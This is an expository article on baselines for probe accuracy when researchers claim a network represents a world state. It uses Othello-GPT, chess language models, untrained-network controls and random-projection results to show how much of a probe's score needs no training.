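# Baselines for probing accuracy in claims that a model represents a world state

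## What does a probe measure, and what would it mean for a model to represent a board?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, because people can't interpret the activations just by reading them. If a probe can recover a word's part of speech or the state of a game board from the activations, researchers often conclude that the network represents that information.

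That inference matters most in the debate over world models. Some researchers think a network trained to continue sequences learns only the surface statistics of its data, while others think it can build an internal representation of the state of the process that produced the data, which is what "world model" means here. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They don't require the network to simulate the results of actions, but they do require looking inside it. Good performance isn't enough to show that a network has a world model, because a program with a large enough lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

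Board games suit the question because a few lines of code can compute the true state after every move. The most studied case is a small network trained on Othello.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs has one of the player's own discs at each end, and then flipping the discs in between to the player's colour. Rows can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and one move can flip discs in several rows. A player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn. The player with more discs at the end wins.

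Discs never move or leave the board, so a filled square stays filled. But its colour can change many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The training data consisted only of lists of moves. Each token (the unit of input) names the square where a player put a disc, and there are 60 tokens because the four centre squares already hold discs. The lists leave out who moved and which discs flipped, and the network never receives a picture of the board or the rules. It would have to work out even that C4 lies below B4. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and represents every token as a vector of 512 numbers. *Automatically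 Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts its size at 25 million parameters.

One version of the network was trained on most of a set of about 140,000 human championship games, and the other on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues checked how often each version's top prediction was an illegal move. The rate was 0.01% for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Recall of whole games cannot explain that result, but a mixture of rules of thumb might.

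### From activations to a score

Othello-GPT turns each move into a 512-number vector and passes it through the layers. In every layer, the attention heads add information from earlier moves to the vector, and a small feed-forward network then adds a transformation of the result. The vector at move $t$ after layer $l$, written $x_t^l$, is called an activation. Attention uses only the current and earlier moves, so $x_t^l$ depends only on the first $t$ moves. An ordinary Othello program can replay those moves to produce the 64 correct labels for the vector.

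A linear probe for one square applies a single matrix to the vector:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times 512}$$

The matrix yields three scores, one each for black, white and empty, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. A full board takes 64 such matrices, or 98,304 adjustable numbers. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of $H$ units in between:

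$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)), \qquad W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times 512},\; W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times H}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe combine features in ways a single matrix cannot, for instance by responding only when two of them occur together.

Training adjusts the matrices so that the probabilities match the labels, and the probe is then scored on positions not used in training. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their pairs of activation and label to training and 20% to validation, so positions from one game could land in both sets. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested on 1,000 separate games, which is cleaner. Both teams fitted a different probe for every layer. They report accuracy averaged over single squares, so a probe with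 75% accuracy gets 16 of a board's 64 squares wrong on average.

### Two ways to label a square

The absolute encoding labels each square black, white or empty. The relative encoding labels each disc "mine" or "yours" from the view of the player to move. A short game shows how they differ. Black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, so black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. Black plays F4 and flips E4, white plays F5 and flips E5, and black plays D6 and flips both D5 and E5. The disc on D4 stays black throughout, but its relative label changes after every move because the turn passes to the other player.

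| After the move | To move | E5, absolute | E5, relative | F4, absolute | F4, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4 (black) | white | black | yours | black | yours |
| F5 (white) | black | white | yours | black | mine |
| D6 (black) | white | black | yours | black | yours |

E5 changes colour twice while its relative label stands still. F4 never changes colour, and its relative label alternates.

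The choice of labels strongly affects what a linear probe can find. On the same trained network, Nanda and colleagues report a best accuracy for linear probes of 75.0% with absolute labels (black or white) and 99.6% with relative ones (mine or yours). Nanda explains the gap in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of the experiments. The network predicts moves for both sides, and swapping all the colours in a position gives white the moves that black had, so "mine" and "yours" are the more natural terms. Suppose the activations hold $m$, equal to +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and $p$, equal to +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then the product $mp$. If the four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ predicts that product better than a coin toss. A probe with a hidden layer can compute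 it, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes with absolute labels did so.

Whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves. If each square has a counter that goes up by 1 when the square's token appears, the square is empty as long as its counter is 0. Attention heads can compute this early in the model. Nanda and colleagues separated empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before any attention, when the vector contains no earlier move, and with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention heads.

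A square's colour can't be computed by such a count. In the game above, D6 turned E5 from white to black. Had white answered F4 with F3 instead of F5, E5 would already have been black and D6 would not have changed it. Because the same token can change a square in one game but not in another, no sum of fixed contributions from each move can give the square's colour. A weighted sum of moves may still fall on the right side of a threshold for many squares, so a linear readout can be fairly accurate even though the function isn't linear.

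### Four claims behind one number

A probe score may serve as evidence for four separate claims: that the activations contain the information, that the information is easy to read out, that training put it there, or that the model uses it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists three reasons why raw accuracy that supports the first and weakest claim does not establish the others: a powerful probe can learn the task itself, probes already reach high accuracy on networks with random weights, and a model may not use information that a probe can decode.

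In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so any network that preserves the moves also preserves the information about the board. Garg accordingly sets the best accuracy that the input allows at exactly 1. Processing can keep or lose this information but cannot add to it. To show that a given probe has found any of it, researchers need to compare the probe's score with guesses that ignore the activations.

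How easily a board can be read from a model's activations depends on the probe. Nanda describes the extreme case, a "probe" so powerful that it extracts the list of moves and then works out the board from scratch. Its accuracy would be perfect but would show only that Othello-GPT retains the moves. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a model's training data, concludes more generally that accuracy is uninformative without a baseline once the probe is expressive enough. Real probes fall between Nanda's extreme and a single matrix, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they gave theirs more hidden units.

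This is why the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg restricts the probe. In Othello, let $w$ be the game in progress, $\alpha$ the step that writes it down as a list of moves, $f_1$ the network up to the chosen layer, and $g$ the probe. The layer contains a world model if

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ returns the true board and $g$ belongs to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear maps. With no limit on $g$, the equation would mostly describe the data. A control task tests the same worry by experiment, by giving the probe random labels that it can only memorise.

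To claim that training put the information there, researchers need to rule out the input and the architecture as its source. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would do the same job. Their example is trained word vectors, which researchers once credited with discovering relations such as that between a country and its capital, although linear projections of plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough version of this geometry. Li and colleagues also exclude tasks that require the state as the answer, because finding it inside the network would then be no surprise. To check the architecture's contribution, researchers usually run the same probe on the same network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, reports that some studies compare against simpler representations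 and others against a randomised model.

The strongest claim is that the model uses its representation of the board, and no probe score can establish that. If one half of the activations held a perfect copy of the board and later layers read only the other half, a probe would score 100%, but that copy would have no effect on the predicted move. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses. Confirming a hypothesis requires an intervention, which means editing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves change as they would if the board itself had changed.

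### What 75% is worth

The linear probe with absolute labels scores 75.0%. The simplest fair comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In Othello that answer is "empty", and Li and colleagues report that it is right on 52.95% of squares. Comparing the probe with a 33% chance level, based on there being three labels, would overstate its performance because the labels are not equally common.

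The two figures may have been swapped. After $t$ moves the board holds $t + 4$ discs, which leaves $60 - t$ of the 64 squares empty. Over moves 1 to 59, an average of 30 squares are empty, or 47%, and Garg puts chance on the Othello board at 46%. So 53% looks more like the error rate of the constant guess than its accuracy. The baseline is about half in either case.

A slightly more informed guess does better. Nanda and colleagues found the most common label for each square at each move number in 60,000 training games, and always guessed that label. This was right 61.8% of the time, without using any information about which moves were played in the game in question.

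Knowing only which squares are empty is enough to close most of the remaining gap. Someone who knew this and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and half of the other 53%, or about 73.5% in total. (With 53% of squares empty, the figure would be 76.5%.) Emptiness is also the part of the board that can be worked out from the moves by simple counting. A score of 75% is therefore roughly what a readout with no information about colour, and hence none about flips, could get. The linear probe may still have found something about colour, and the same kind of probe did somewhat better in the original experiments, at close to 80%. Li and colleagues also point out that a probe can beat the constant guess even on a network that has never been trained.

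## How accurate are probes on networks that were never trained?

Researchers measure the untrained-network baseline by running the same games through an untrained network with the same architecture as the trained one, then fitting a new probe to its activations. This probe's accuracy comes from the input, the architecture and the probe itself, so only accuracy above the baseline can be due to training.

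### Othello-GPT with random weights

In the original Othello-GPT paper, Li and colleagues fitted linear and nonlinear probes with absolute labels to all eight layers of three networks: one with random weights, one trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
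|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

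Linear probes on the untrained network classify 71.1% to 73.3% of squares correctly. Training on synthetic games raises the best accuracy only to 79.6%, which reduces the errors from about 17 squares per board to about 13. Li and colleagues called the improvement marginal and concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. This later turned out to be true only for absolute labels.

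The best probe on an untrained network scores 73.3%, no higher than the 73.5% expected from knowing which squares are empty and guessing the colours of the others at random. The probe may reach its score differently, by missing some empty squares but getting more than half of the colours right.

Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduces the lowest error on the untrained network only from 26.7% to 25.4%. On the synthetic-game network, it reduces the lowest error from 20.4% to 1.7%, about one square per board. This is good evidence that the nonlinear probe was not simply working out the board by itself. If it could do that from any record of the moves, it should have done much better on the untrained network too. But random layers may keep the moves in a form that is harder for the probe to use, which would weaken this evidence.

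The error also changes from layer to layer differently in trained and untrained networks. In the untrained network, the linear error rises slightly at every layer, and the nonlinear error varies by no more than one percentage point. In the synthetic-game network, the nonlinear error falls steadily until layer 7 and rises in layer 8. The championship network reaches its lowest error, 9.4%, at layer 4. A steady fall over several layers, which the architecture alone doesn't produce, suggests that the trained networks compute the board in stages.

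Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.10 percentage points, far too small to explain the gaps in the table. Li and colleagues don't state whether each repeat also drew new weights for the untrained network. If the repeats only refitted the probes, the standard deviations don't measure how much one random network differs from another.

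Li and colleagues also plotted the probe weights for each square as a point and joined the points of neighbouring squares. The plots for the trained networks somewhat resembled the grid of the board, while the plot for the untrained network was a jumbled version of the grid, but not completely random. A board-like plot of probe weights therefore needs an untrained baseline just as much as an accuracy figure does.

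In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) summarise these results by comparing an error of 26.2% on the untrained network with 1.7% on the trained one, both at layer 7. Using each network's best layer makes little difference, giving 25.4% against 1.7%. Their remark that linear probes performed "close to random" is easier to misread. Linear probes on the trained network scored close to those on the randomly initialised one, but far better than a constant guess.

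### A conflicting result for the same architecture

Nanda and colleagues also tested linear probes on an untrained network. In their table, these probes are 37% accurate in the first column and 33.9% to 35.5% accurate in the other seven. Li and colleagues' linear probes were about twice as accurate on an untrained network of the same design.

The low scores are odd even without that comparison, because they are well below the scores from always guessing "empty" and from guessing by square and move number (61.8%). Even if a probe can extract nothing useful from the activations, training should push it towards the most common answer, so a properly fitted probe should not end up at 34%.

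Neither the paper nor its appendix explains these figures. The appendix lists one set of training settings for linear probes, with none specific to the untrained network. The paper doesn't specify whether the probe on that network used absolute or relative labels, but confusing the two could not by itself produce such a low score. It would scramble only the colours, so a probe that recognised empty squares would still be right on at least 47% of the board.

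The numbers are more consistent with a probe that was never fitted. Picking one of three labels at random is right a third of the time, however common each label is, and most of the row is within two percentage points of that. Alternatively, the row may list error rates by mistake. The accuracies would then be 63% to 66%, higher than the guess by square and move number but lower than Li and colleagues' 71% to 73%. Nothing in the paper confirms either explanation.

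The rows of the table also seem to number the layers differently. In the first column, linear probes are 62.2% accurate with absolute labels and 90.9% accurate with relative ones. The paper defines this column as the vector before any attention, which contains only the latest move and its place in the game. No probe could predict 90.9% of the board correctly from that, so the row for relative labels probably starts one layer later. This suggests the rows came from separate runs, which makes an error in one of them more plausible.

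The scores for trained networks are better supported. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted new linear probes with relative labels to Othello-GPT and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. Accuracy in the last three layers was between 99.4% and 99.5%, close to the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues report.

The discrepancy in the untrained scores remains unexplained, and the "Randomized" row should not serve as a baseline until someone resolves it. Nanda and colleagues have published their code, so a rerun could do that. Taken at face value, the row implies that training adds more than 60 percentage points of accuracy, although a simple guess that uses no network already achieves much of that gain. For absolute labels, Li and colleagues' 73.3% is a usable alternative. For relative labels, one can compare against Garg's linear readout of disc placements, which uses no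 network and reaches 80.3%. The best linear probe on a trained network scores 19 points higher, which is still a large gap.

### Chess models

The championship version of Othello-GPT did much worse than the synthetic one, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that its small training set was the cause. Karvonen therefore trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess.

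A linear probe for each square predicts one of 13 labels: blank, or one of six piece types for either player. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives the accuracy per square at the best layer.

| Network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The probes come in two sets, one for white's moves and one for black's. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so absolute and relative labels are equivalent. This avoids the problem that limits linear probes with absolute labels in Othello, where a single probe has to work for both players' turns.

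How good 75% is depends on how many squares are blank, which Karvonen doesn't report. The rules of chess at least give a lower limit. A game starts with 32 pieces on 64 squares, and no move adds to the total, so at least half of the squares are blank in every position. If positions hold $n$ pieces on average, the majority-class baseline is

$$m = 1 - \frac{n}{64}$$

Always answering "blank" would be right for 50% of squares with 32 pieces on the board, 62.5% with 24 and 75% with 16. It would therefore match the untrained networks only if half of the pieces were gone in an average position, which seems unlikely because the average covers whole games, including the openings. The untrained networks probably beat this constant guess, but the lead could be anything from a few percentage points to nearly 25.

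Karvonen's scores for each type of piece are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For bishops, the score combines the share of the probe's "bishop" answers that are correct with the share of actual bishops it finds. On the untrained networks, the F1 score is about 0.82 for blank squares, 0.64 to 0.68 for kings, and 0.47 to 0.52 for bishops and knights. On the trained networks, it is at least 0.97 for every label.

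The F1 score of 0.82 for blank squares is easy to reach if most squares are blank. Always answering "blank" scores $2m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the share of squares that are blank, and this reaches 0.82 when 70% of them are. The scores for the pieces are more informative because this constant guess would score 0 on all of them.

But even those scores may not reflect the game in progress. Every standard chess game starts from the same position, and some pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time, so a probe for a corner square could always predict "rook" and often be right. A fairer baseline would guess the most common content of each square at each move number, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. This baseline would be right on all 64 squares at the first move. Karvonen doesn't report one, so it's unclear how much information about a particular game can be recovered from the untrained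 networks. The gap of 24 to 25 points between trained and untrained networks is still strong evidence that training matters for how accurately a probe can recover the board. Karvonen made the same comparison for player skill and found a somewhat smaller gap.

### When training adds little or nothing

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network and its training the same and varied the rules of Othello. They measured how well probes with relative labels read the board, and fitted the same probes to a randomly initialised network and to the raw list of moves. Their measure, Probe Skill, corrects for label frequency:

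$$\text{Probe Skill} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{trivial}}}$$

For board states, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's error rate and $L_{\text{trivial}}$ is the error rate of always guessing each square's most common label. A value of 0 means the probe is no better than this guess, and 1 means it makes no errors.

Under the standard rules, a linear probe on the trained network scores 0.975. Training gives the probes an advantage over both baselines only in versions of the game where discs flip. In one version without flips, players still place discs by the standard rule, but the discs they enclose keep their colour. Every game then fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Every probe scores 1.000 in this version, including those on the randomly initialised network, so probes can read the board perfectly from an untrained network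 if the rules are simple enough.

In another version without flips, players can place a disc next to any of their own. The board is less predictable than the checkerboard, but a linear probe still scores no better on the trained network's activations than on the raw list of moves. It scores 0.988 on both.

Brodjian and colleagues found something similar outside board games. In their artificial world, Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed in front of an observer, and the network sees only a one-dimensional image of them. The probes predict the position and velocity of both discs. With a nonlinear probe, the untrained network comes within 0.03 of the trained one in every version except the one where a disc disappears for up to 12 frames and the network has to keep updating its position until it reappears. In both environments, the benefit of training appears when the network has to keep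 a state up to date, by flipping discs on the board or tracking a hidden disc.

The difference is even smaller in an example from chemistry. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that assembles molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients. SynFlowNet is a GFlowNet, a type of model that learns to generate many different candidates with a high reward. The reward here was drug-likeness, a standard score calculated from a molecule's properties.

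The researchers fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties to the network's internal vectors for 32,054 molecules, then did the same with an untrained network of identical architecture. For drug-likeness, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. $R^2$ measures the share of the variation that a probe explains, not its accuracy. The difference of 0.005 is smaller than the variation between probe runs, even though training was aimed at drug-likeness. The largest gain from training was 0.036, and for molecular size and weight the probes did slightly better on the untrained network.

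SynFlowNet learned something that the probes don't detect, since the trained network generates drug-like molecules that chemists could make and the untrained one cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that the probe scores reflect the architecture and the description of the atoms in the input. They used only one random initialisation and did not repeat the control on a stricter split that keeps molecules with the same core structure together. Fixing these limitations seems unlikely to make the 0.005 difference substantial.

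### Comparing scores across studies

The best untrained scores for Othello and chess look similar, at 73.3% and 75.0% for linear probes. They cannot be ranked, because the accuracy available from guessing differs. If $a$ is a probe's accuracy and $m$ that of the guess, the same correction as in Probe Skill gives

$$S = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-m}$$

Applied to the two untrained networks, it produces very different results depending on the guess.

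| Untrained network | Accuracy | Guess and its accuracy | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 73.3% | "empty", 47% | 0.50 |
| Othello | 73.3% | by square and move number, 61.8% | 0.30 |
| Chess, 8 layers | 75.0% | "blank", 50% (32 pieces on average) | 0.50 |
| Chess, 8 layers | 75.0% | "blank", 62.5% (24 pieces on average) | 0.33 |

Measured against the simplest guess, the chess network would do as well as Othello-GPT only if no pieces were ever captured. With an average of 24 pieces on the board, it does much worse, even though its accuracy is higher. Using the better guess for Othello brings the two close again, but Karvonen reports no equivalent guess for chess.

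The choice of test positions matters for the same reason. Over the first 20 moves of an Othello game, an average of 49.5 of the 64 squares are empty, so always answering "empty" is right 77% of the time. Over moves 40 to 59, it is right only 16% of the time. A study that tested its probes mainly on openings would have a much higher majority-class baseline than one that used whole games, even with the same network and labels.

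Comparing a trained and an untrained network within one study avoids part of this problem. The guess affects both networks equally, so the share of the untrained network's errors that training removes doesn't depend on $m$. With each network at its best layer, that share is 24% for linear probes and 93% for nonlinear probes on Li and colleagues' synthetic-game network, and 63% for nonlinear probes on the championship network. It is 96% for Karvonen's 8-layer chess model and 98% for the 16-layer one. For drug-likeness in SynFlowNet, training removes about 1% of the variation left unexplained with the untrained network.

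These percentages still don't rank the networks by how well they represent their worlds. The errors a probe makes on an untrained network may be easy to remove in one game and hard to remove in another, and a simple function of the input might remove many of them without a trained network.

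## Why can a board be partly read from random weights?

An untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, but its activations still depend on the moves it receives. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that their untrained network's scores did not surprise them, since even random weights should preserve some information about the moves. The architecture determines which information is preserved and whether a linear probe can decode it.

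### From random vectors to played squares

Othello-GPT starts by looking up a vector of 512 numbers for the latest move and adding another vector for the move's place in the game. Before training, all these numbers are random. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so each move gets a direction that overlaps little with any other move's. The cosine of the angle between two such directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 for $d = 512$. Of the 1,770 pairs formed by the 60 possible moves, only about one should have a cosine with an absolute value above 0.15.

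This lets us add several move vectors and still tell which ones are in the sum. Suppose every vector has length 1, and take the dot product of the sum with the vector for D6. If D6 is in the sum, it contributes 1. Every other move in the sum contributes a small random number, and 59 of these together have a standard deviation of about 0.34, so this check would make a fair number of mistakes late in the game. A fitted probe can do better because it can use a direction other than the D6 vector. Sixty random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some direction has a dot product of exactly 1 with the D6 vector and exactly 0 with the other 59.

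The attention heads do the adding. Each head averages the vectors of the current and earlier moves, with weights that depend on a score for each move. If the network's initial weights are small, the scores are close to zero, and each of the $t$ moves so far gets a weight of about $1/t$. Leaving out the rescaling steps and the feed-forward network, the activation after the first layer is roughly

$$x_t \approx e_{m_t} + p_t + \frac{1}{t}\,A\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(e_{m_s} + p_s\right)$$

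where $e_{m_s}$ is the vector for move $s$, $p_s$ is the vector for its place in the game, and $A$ is a random matrix that stands for all the heads together. Multiplying by $A$ turns and stretches the move vectors but keeps them apart, because a random square matrix is almost certain to be invertible. The terms $e_{m_t}$ and $p_t$ are still there because each layer only adds to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it carries the mixture of moves forward to the later layers.

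The formula combines about 240 different random vectors, fewer than the 512 dimensions. A linear probe can therefore find a direction for each square that gives $1/t$ if a player has moved there and 0 if not. A threshold such as $1/(2t)$ separates the two, and the probe can compute it from $p_t$, which identifies the move number. In this simplified network, the probe could therefore read exactly which squares are empty. The real network adds more random terms at every layer, which may be why the error on the untrained network rises slightly with depth.

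Swapping two earlier moves leaves the sum in the formula unchanged, so the sum shows which squares hold discs but not who placed them. It also omits the order of play, on which flips depend. Garg's readout of disc placements, which reaches 80%, uses the information about who placed each disc. A real network retains some information about order, because the attention weights are never quite equal and the feed-forward network combines each move with its place before the next layer averages again. This doesn't seem to help the probes much, since their accuracy on the untrained network hardly improves after the first layer.

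### Random projections and reservoir computing

Researchers used random weights as a tool long before using them as a baseline. A random projection multiplies data by a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this roughly preserves the distances between data points if the new space has enough dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a classification problem is more likely to have a linear solution after a nonlinear mapping into a space with many dimensions. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, use both results to explain why random networks can work so well.

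Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences. It feeds the input into a fixed random system, the reservoir, and trains only a linear readout of the reservoir's state. Fitting a linear probe to an untrained Othello-GPT is the same procedure, but the goal is to measure how much of the trained network's probe accuracy is possible without training, rather than to build a useful readout.

The best-known reservoirs are echo state networks, in which a random recurrent network updates its state at every step. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) points out that such a network feeds its output back into itself, so earlier inputs affect how it processes later ones. According to Wieting and Kiela, the network is useful when it has the echo state property, which means that the history of inputs alone determines the state and the influence of older states fades.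 This fading would be a disadvantage in Othello, where a square stays filled for the rest of the game. A random transformer with nearly equal attention weights avoids this problem because the first move counts about as much as the latest one.

Random layers can even be useful in a working transformer. Shen and Baevski (2020), in *Reservoir Transformers*, left some layers at their random initial values throughout training and still obtained strong performance. The other layers were trained, so the experiment only shows that random layers pass on information in a form that trained layers can use, which is also all that a successful probe needs.

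### How far knowing the empty squares goes

If a share $\varepsilon$ of squares is empty, and someone identifies all of them and gets a share $q$ of the disc colours right, the accuracy is

$$a = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q$$

Guessing the colour of each occupied square by coin toss ($q = 0.5$) gives an accuracy of about 73.5% if 47% of squares are empty, and 76.5% with Li and colleagues' figure of 52.95%. A footnote in their paper puts the error of always guessing "empty" at 47%, so they evidently mean 52.95% as an accuracy. That figure would require the positions to come after 26 moves on average instead of 30, which would happen if the data left out roughly the last eight moves of each game.

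Whichever share of empty squares is correct, linear probes could reach their scores on the untrained network without information about flips. The nonlinear probes reach 74.6%, about one point above the lower estimate. If the share is 47%, a nonlinear probe that identified every empty square would need to get 52% of the disc colours right, barely better than chance.

If black and white discs aren't equally common, always guessing the more common colour does better than a coin toss, so the coin-toss calculation gives a minimum accuracy for someone who knows which squares are empty. After the first move, for example, black always has four of the five discs, so guessing "black" for every disc is right 80% of the time. A probe that can read the move number can use such regularities without any information about the flips in a particular game.

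The calculation also leads to a prediction for each stage of the game. After $t$ moves there are $60 - t$ empty squares and $t + 4$ discs, so the expected accuracy is

$$a_t = \frac{60-t}{64} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t+4}{64} = \frac{124-t}{128}$$

A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would average 96% accuracy after the first move, 81% after 20 moves, 66% after 40 and 51% after 59. Plotting the accuracy of probes on an untrained network against the move number would show whether it falls in the same way. That would be a better test than comparing averages, which can agree for other reasons. Li and colleagues did not fit separate probes for empty and filled squares, so we can only infer how much emptiness contributed to the scores from their untrained network.

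The trained network provides some support for this, since the first attention heads raised Nanda and colleagues' accuracy on whether squares were empty from 76.8% to 98.9%. The lower figure is almost exactly what the move number alone would give. Always marking the four centre squares as filled, and giving the other 60 whichever label was more common at that move, would be right 76.2% of the time over a full game. Nearly all the information about which squares are empty therefore comes from the first attention heads.

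Nanda and colleagues also examined how the trained heads do this. They multiplied each move's embedding by a head's weight matrices to get the vector that the head writes into later positions, then compared this vector with the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square. With the best-matching head, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the heads write something close to "not empty". This is the mechanism from the formula above, with learned matrices in place of random ones. Training also produced heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads preserve the information about who placed each disc, which is lost when attention weights are equal.

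This argument doesn't apply to Karvonen's chess models, whose untrained versions scored about 75%. Chess pieces move, so a square named in the game record may well be empty. The models also read the game one character at a time, and a sum of character vectors cannot distinguish "e4 d5" from "e5 d4". The untrained score more likely comes from the starting position and the move number.

### Earlier results from language research

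Language researchers found strong untrained baselines several years before Othello-GPT. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks with untrained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They fitted probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech (45 labels) and its supertag (1,327 labels), which describes how the word combines with others in the sentence. They also varied the amount of labelled data used to train the probes.

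The table compares the first recurrent layer of the untrained network with the better layer of a network trained on 63 million sentences to predict words in both directions. "Guess" means giving each word its most frequent label. All figures are percentages.

| Probe training data | Part of speech, untrained | Part of speech, trained | Part of speech, guess | Supertag, untrained | Supertag, trained | Supertag, guess |
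|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it is 20 and 22 points behind, and no better than the guess. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were reading the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising which labels go with which combinations of words. Such memorising takes many labelled examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had apparently replaced some of the information about the input words with information about grammar.

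A single comparison between a trained and an untrained network can mislead because the gap in probe accuracy depends on how much data the probe gets. In Othello, data is practically unlimited. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for their linear probes, although about 100,000 samples were enough. Accuracy at detecting empty squares should depend less on the amount of data than accuracy at detecting parts of speech, because a single direction per square works for every game and the probe has no combinations to memorise. Measuring accuracy with less and less probe data would show how much of an untrained network's score depends on memorising.

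Wieting and Kiela asked how much trained sentence encoders gain over random ones. Their simplest random encoder multiplied each word's vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, which ignores word order. The other two were a random LSTM and an echo state network. All three produced vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Wieting and Kiela trained only the classifier on top. Over ten tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the random encoders, though it used older word vectors.

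Their probing tasks show the same division between content and order that the formula for Othello-GPT predicts. When the task was to identify which of 1,000 words was in a sentence, the simplest random encoder scored 97.1%, more than InferSent's 93.5% and SkipThought's 79.9%. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the same encoder scored 49.8%, no better than chance, because a pooled sum keeps no information about order. The random echo state network, which is recurrent and so keeps some of that information, reached 62.9%, and SkipThought reached 69.4%.

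The number of dimensions also mattered. Averages of the original 300-dimensional word vectors scored 87.5% at identifying words, and the random projection to 4,096 dimensions raised this by almost 10 points without adding any information. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same size. An untrained copy of Othello-GPT meets this condition, but the list of moves given directly to a probe does not.

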